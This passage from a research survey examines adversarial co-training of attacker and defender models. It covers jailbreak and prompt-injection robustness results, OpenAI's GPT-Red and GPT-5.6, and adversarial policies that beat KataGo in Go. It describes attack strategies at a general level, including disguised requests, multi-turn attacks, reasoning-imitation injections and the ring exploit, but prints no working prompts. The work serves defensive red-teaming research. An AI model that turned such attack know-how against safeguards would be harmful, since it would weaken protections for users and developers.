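Pahwa and colleagues gave all the co-trained versions the same budget of attack attempts, so the full method didn't win by making more attempts. It may, however, use a limited budget better. Comparing a model with its own second attempt uses two attempts on one task to train one model, while comparing two models trains both. In the code-security game, this let each model train on 500 different tasks instead of 250 tasks twice. The full method's lead over the second-attempt method shrank from 3.5 points of balanced accuracy to 1.2 as the budget grew. The version with an ordinary baseline covered as many tasks as the full method but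 stayed about 2.3 points behind, so coverage can't explain that gap.

### When pool members become alike

A pool of fifty attackers adds little if they all use the same tactic, such as presenting a harmful request as part of a crime novel. Pahwa and colleagues start every model in a population from the same trained checkpoint, so their attackers begin as copies and have to diverge. The tournament described earlier encourages this by replacing the weakest model and favouring distinctive tactics.

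Removing both features from the code-security game made the models more similar. The attacks varied along 3.2 of six tactical dimensions, down from 5.4, and balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications fell by 1.2 points. More runs also collapsed, meaning, for example, that the reviewer accepted or rejected nearly everything, or the attacker used almost the same strategy every time. Collapses rose from 1 in 12 runs to 5 in 12, but with so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The drop in accuracy is better supported (*p* = 0.02).

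The researchers removed the tournament and the diversity term together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more. How the tournament creates replacements seems less important. Copying a strong model, instead of mutating one or combining two, made the result only 0.3 points worse, which could be noise.

Together, the four jailbreak attackers also used an average of 5.4 of the six attack families, compared with 3.1 for a single pair. Four attackers can cover more families than one even if each is just as narrow, but total coverage is what matters for training the guard.

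Opponents that look different may still behave alike. In Core War, programs from independent runs became more similar in which opponents they could beat, while their source code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak and visible only across many runs. Attackers in a pool could likewise word their prompts differently but exploit the same weakness in the defender.

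Variety of topic can also be misleading, because a defender that sees one kind of disguise applied to ten topics has practised against only one disguise. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* reports that members of its population concentrated on different harmful topics and also developed different strategies, and the difference in strategies matters more here.

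A shared base model may further limit the attackers' variety. Zhang and colleagues built their attackers and defender on the same model and acknowledge that attackers from other model families might find weaknesses theirs missed.

Developers can also encourage variety without a population. Tava lists methods that reward an attacker for novelty or for attacks that differ from its past attempts, and Rainbow Teaming, which searches for effective and varied attacks. Kumar and colleagues use a similar search within each round of *Digital Red Queen*. Their search sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, then keeps the best of each type. Without this sorting, the evolved programs were weaker, especially in later rounds.

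### What a pool costs

Storing opponents as adapters takes far less memory than storing separate full-size models. Pahwa and colleagues' eight adapters are each about 0.1% of the size of the base model, and they can all share one copy of it. A full jailbreak run takes about six hours on a machine with four GPUs.

Testing opponents against each other takes more compute. Raj and Deb point out that the number of pairings is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of defenders, and that every test requires language model calls. With 20 attackers, 20 defenders and 100 harmful goals, testing every pairing on every goal takes 40,000 exchanges. Adding one attacker and one defender takes another 4,100. Raj and Deb suggest testing only a sample of opponents or predicting the results with a model that needs less compute.

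Using past opponents also reduces the share of exchanges each side can learn from. Both sides can learn when the current attacker faces the current defender, but past opponents are frozen, so only the current model can learn from facing one. If half of all exchanges involve a past opponent, split equally between past attackers and past defenders, each side learns from only three-quarters of the exchanges.

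As with stored prompts, uniform sampling becomes less useful as the pool grows. With 100 attackers, the newest one appears in only 1% of the defender's exchanges. Favouring attackers that still win, as AlphaStar's league did, makes better use of training. But win rates go out of date as the defender changes, so developers have to keep retesting old attackers, including those that had stopped winning.

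## Do co-trained defenders withstand attackers they never trained against?

An opponent pool contains only attackers produced during training, so a defender may beat all of them and still fail against others. Co-trained language models resist many jailbreaks from outside training much better than they did before it, although some collections of jailbreaks still work most of the time. A harder test is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. Researchers did this in the board game Go after nine rounds of attack and defence, and the new attacker won most of its games unless the defender had a large search budget.

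### Adapting and frozen attackers

Co-training has to update the attacker as well as the defender, so it should produce a more robust defender than a frozen attacker would for the same effort. In the code-security game that Pahwa and colleagues built, adapting attackers did produce a better defender than frozen ones. Adding the result for a single co-trained pair makes the reason less clear:

| Defender's training | Balanced accuracy on unfamiliar applications |
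|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3% |
| Against frozen attackers | 60.8% |
| One adapting attacker, one defender | 61.4% |
| Four adapting attackers, four defenders | 64.8% |

Training against a single adapting attacker made the defender only 0.6 points better than training against the frozen attackers, a difference about the size of the statistical error in these comparisons. Most of the advantage appears only with four attackers. Those four start as copies of one supervised model, so freezing them removes their variety as well as their ability to adapt, and variety may explain much of the gap. These results can't settle the question because the single-pair setup also had fewer defenders and assigned credit differently.

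Freezing the attackers would have saved little time in this game. A run takes about eight hours on a four-GPU machine, mostly spent building and testing applications. Writing the edits, reviewing them and updating the models takes less than two hours.

In OpenAI's smaller prompt-injection experiments, defenders that faced a learning attacker ended up more robust than those that faced frozen ones, but the frozen attackers were ordinary models instructed to attack, with no training in how to do it. Wallace and colleagues therefore varied both whether the attacker was trained and whether it kept changing, and either could explain the difference in robustness. A fairer comparison would use an attacker that was trained and then frozen.

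Li and Song report that freezing MACE's attacker raised attack success by 12.8%. As with their other ablations, this figure could be in percentage points, which would raise the rate from MACE's average of 8.8% to 21.6%, or a relative increase, which would raise it to only 9.9%.

An adaptive attacker can learn to write tasks that don't help the defender improve. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a system for agents that use tools, the attacker earns the negative of the defender's average reward. Suppose the defender makes four attempts at each of two adversarial tasks. It scores −2 every time on the first task, and −2 twice and +2 twice on the second. The attacker earns 2 for the first task and 0 for the second, so it learns to write more tasks like the first. But the defender learns from differences among its scores on the same task, and its scores on the first task are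 all the same.

Wang and colleagues respond by giving more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary. In this example, the weights are 1 − λ for the first task and 1 + λ for the second, where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The attacker gets less credit for the first task, which always defeats the defender, and the defender learns more from the second. But the weight also multiplies negative credit. The second task earned the attacker less than its average reward, so the adjustment makes the attacker abandon that task faster.

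### Fixed collections of jailbreaks

Pahwa and colleagues tested their jailbreak guard on two public benchmarks whose test requests they had kept out of training. HarmBench measures attack success rate, and StrongREJECT scores harm from 0 to 1.

| Guard | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0.52 |
| Supervised training only | 16.8% | 0.34 |
| Supervised training, then co-training | 7.2% | 0.19 |

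Supervised training accounts for almost three-quarters of the fall in successful attacks on HarmBench. Co-training then stopped more than half of the attacks that still worked, all of which came from outside the training loop. However, the co-trained guard had more training in total, so the table can't show how much of that improvement required an opponent. The guard had also trained on 80 other HarmBench requests, so the test requests were new but came from the same benchmark.

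MAGIC's results depend far more on the type of attack. According to figures Pahwa and colleagues quote from the MAGIC paper, co-training cut the success rate of disguised requests in the WildGuardTest benchmark from 36.5% to 2.3%. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 85.4% of the time, down from 94.9%.

Wen and colleagues call MAGIC a multi-turn framework, but each training exchange is a single prompt and answer, so the defender got no practice at noticing harm that builds up over a conversation. The 2.3% figure may be too low, because it comes from Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the training rewards.

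Self-RedTeam and the version with separate adapters have a similar weakness, even against single prompts. La Malfa and colleagues tested both on the WildJailbreak, DAN and HarmBench benchmarks:

| Qwen defender | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% |
| 3 billion, Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| 3 billion, separate adapters | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
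| 7 billion, before training | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% |
| 7 billion, Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| 7 billion, separate adapters | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% |
| 14 billion, before training | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| 14 billion, Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| 14 billion, separate adapters | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% |

Every trained defender improved on all three benchmarks, yet at least 66% of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked against each of them. This is surprising because the training seeds came from a separate part of WildJailbreak, so the defenders had trained on similar requests. The attacks probably worked because of how the requests were disguised, and the training attackers apparently didn't produce many of WildJailbreak's disguises.

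Training against a stronger attacker didn't reliably help either. At 7 billion parameters, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded against the base model more than twice as often as Self-RedTeam's attacker did. But the defender trained with it did slightly worse on WildJailbreak, slightly better on DAN and the same on HarmBench.

These absolute rates are hard to compare across papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 39% on DAN for an untrained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, while La Malfa and colleagues measured 61%. Comparisons between rows of the table are safer.

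### GPT-5.6 and the attacker that helped train it

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the largest defender in this literature, and its results concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues first trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against earlier models up to GPT-5.5, then mixed its attacks into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. This setup is close to the missing comparison with a trained but frozen attacker. But OpenAI didn't train a second GPT-5.6 against a changing attacker, so we can't tell which would have worked better.

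Wallace and colleagues held out three kinds of test:

- **Stronger attacks.** They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by average success against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
- **Unfamiliar datasets.** They kept one dataset from each domain, such as web search, out of training.
- **An unfamiliar domain.** They left out all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent.

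GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on each of these tests, and 89% on the best one. Some of the attacks counted as successful reflect labeling mistakes or ambiguous tasks, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from scoring 100%.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, which neither model had trained on. GPT-Red could test drafts as usual, and OpenAI turned off the other protections it normally places around its models. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, though an attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that human competitors had written for those scenarios, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

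However, only the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and so had practised against its style. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. That is impressive progress against a known weakness, though the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red. To measure GPT-5.6's remaining weaknesses, OpenAI could freeze it and continue training GPT-Red, or a different attacker, against it.

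Defences often look worse when tested against attackers they never trained against. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

### A superhuman Go program with a simple weakness

Go is a detailed example of what a new attacker can do. Two players place stones on a grid, and a player removes a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions before each move. With enough search, it is far stronger than any human.

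In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained an attacker against it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random weights and played weak, early versions of KataGo first, then stronger versions as its win rate rose.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and the attacker's training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions.

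A second attacker, trained against the patched program, used a very different strategy. It induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the whole ring, because KataGo didn't recognize the threat. The attacker won all 1,048 test games when the patched KataGo didn't search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched version, the attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

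This attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players, so Wang and colleagues treat the result as evidence that strong average play doesn't imply good protection against the worst case.

KataGo's developer responded by training the program on rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions that contained rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained versions defended well against the original ring attacker, and a later version never lost to it.

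Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the fix was narrow. When they trained the ring attacker further against a newer KataGo, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This training used 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence and changed the attacker's strategy only slightly.

Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The developer added examples of both new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker that beat the updated program.

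### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Tseng and colleagues also ran a procedure much closer to co-training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker stopped improving. The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won most games or used up its compute budget. The defender's training data included games from every earlier round, which acted as a replay buffer.

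This worked by the usual measures. Each new defender, examining 256 positions per move, learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time. Later defenders beat earlier attackers, and later attackers beat earlier defenders, as in the made-up progress run. Defenders that used at least modest search showed little sign of forgetting or cycling.

The final defender was still vulnerable to both the attacker from the last round and a new attacker that had trained only against that defender. The table shows these results and those from the earlier experiments. The third column gives the number of positions the defender examined before each move.

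| Defender | Attacker | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker that exploits the repetition rule | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
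| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The fresh attacker started from an early version of the original ring attacker that could beat KataGo only when KataGo didn't search. It never trained against the defenders from the first eight rounds. It was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final defender, and it won 81% of games at a setting that Tseng and colleagues consider superhuman for KataGo.

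But the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move, and training the attacker further no longer helped. A second new attacker also failed against deep search. The original ring attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at that setting, so nine rounds of training had helped the defender somewhat.

The defender was still vulnerable at high search settings, although the fresh attacker's results alone would make it look almost safe. The ninth-round attacker won 42% of games when the defender examined 16 times as many positions. This attacker had trained more than the fresh one, with compute equal to 26% of the defender's, and had built on the attacks from every earlier round. A fresh attacker may therefore miss weaknesses that one trained over many rounds can find, so a thorough evaluation needs both.

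The nine-round run also shows how a stalled attacker can make a defender look stronger than it is. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the attacker did poorly against the defender from the same round, but the ninth-round attacker beat all three of those defenders, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no more robust than the final one and that their attackers had become stuck.

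Nearly all the successful attacks used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human player would find the different versions about equally easy to stop. The defender seems to have learned the particular rings in its training data without learning the general idea.

To test whether KataGo's weakness came from its type of neural network, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer. A ring attacker that they retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move, which rules out that explanation. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays a copy of itself may have little reason to explore strategies that neither copy uses, but their experiments don't confirm this.

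### Does the lesson carry over to language models?

A robust defender should be easier to build for Go than for jailbreaks. An attacker in Go has at most a few hundred moves to choose from each turn, whereas a jailbreak can be any text. The rules determine the winner, so neither side can exploit a judge's mistakes. A Go program also doesn't have to remain helpful to harmless users while it defends itself, and KataGo was already superhuman. If nine rounds of training couldn't remove one family of attacks under these conditions, there is little reason to expect a similar procedure to remove all jailbreaks.

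Other differences favour language models. KataGo has to make a move in every position, but a chat model can refuse. A general tendency to refuse suspicious requests may stop many attacks at once, though it also causes some over-refusal. A language model has also been trained on a wide range of text about harmful requests before its safety training starts, so it may recognise a familiar harmful aim even when the disguise is new. GPT-5.6's results on held-out domains are consistent with this, but the high attack success rates on WildJailbreak show that smaller models often fail to recognise such aims.

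The Go attackers also had unusually good access to KataGo. They could consult its network while planning their moves and could play as many games against it as their budget allowed. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has at least as much access, but someone who attacks a commercial chatbot usually sees only its answers, and the company may notice thousands of suspicious requests and close the account.

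Tseng and colleagues also trained against a single line of attackers, each continuing from the last, while several language-model systems train populations or keep pools of past opponents. They suggest that population-based methods, such as policy-space response oracles, might discover the ring attack and train the defender to resist it. The Go results are therefore strongest as evidence of what a cross-play matrix can miss, since a defender can improve steadily against every opponent in its training run and still be easy for a new one to beat.

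The language-model tests described above don't show whether the same is true of jailbreak defenders. PAIR and the other outside methods adapt their prompts, but their attacking models don't learn from one target to the next. Pahwa and colleagues' final attacker came from the same training run as their guard, and GPT-Red had helped train GPT-5.6.

### Robustness as the cost of an attack

A common reply is that a defender doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Locks and encryption are useful because breaking them takes more resources than most people have, and a defender that makes jailbreaks slower and more expensive is useful for the same reason. Tseng and colleagues partly adopt this view, since one of their measures of robustness is how much compute it takes to train an attacker that wins.

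By that measure, the benefit of nine rounds depended on how much the defender searched. At 256 positions per move, the fresh attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to exploit the undefended KataGo, so the extra training hadn't increased the compute needed for a successful attack at this setting. At 4,096 positions per move, the fresh attacker was still losing nearly every game after 1,401 GPU-days. The compute needed had clearly increased at this setting, at least for an attacker that started without training from the earlier rounds.

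The cost of attacking a language model depends on the number of attempts as well as the cost of finding a method. Suppose a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 2% per attempt. The attacker then needs 50 attempts on average instead of 5. If each attempt costs ten cents, the average cost of one harmful answer rises from 50 cents to $5. This would discourage someone who is merely curious, but not someone who badly wants the answer. Huang and colleagues' guardrail has the same limitation. They measured a fourfold rise in the attacker's costs, but a round still cost less than $5.

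The comparison also has to use the lowest-effort attack that works. MAGIC made disguised single prompts much harder to use, but attackers can switch to a multi-turn conversation, which still worked 85% of the time.

Blocking a known attack takes relatively little compute, which gives developers one advantage. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. A company that learns of each new jailbreak quickly could therefore keep up using less compute than its opponents. But it has to see the attack first, and a person who has found a working jailbreak has a strong incentive to keep it private.

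The cost of discovering an attack also matters less once other people can reuse it. Wang and colleagues found that their ring attack worked against several other Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn to use it by hand. A jailbreak prompt is even easier to copy. The first attacker might spend thousands of dollars finding one, but others can then use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.
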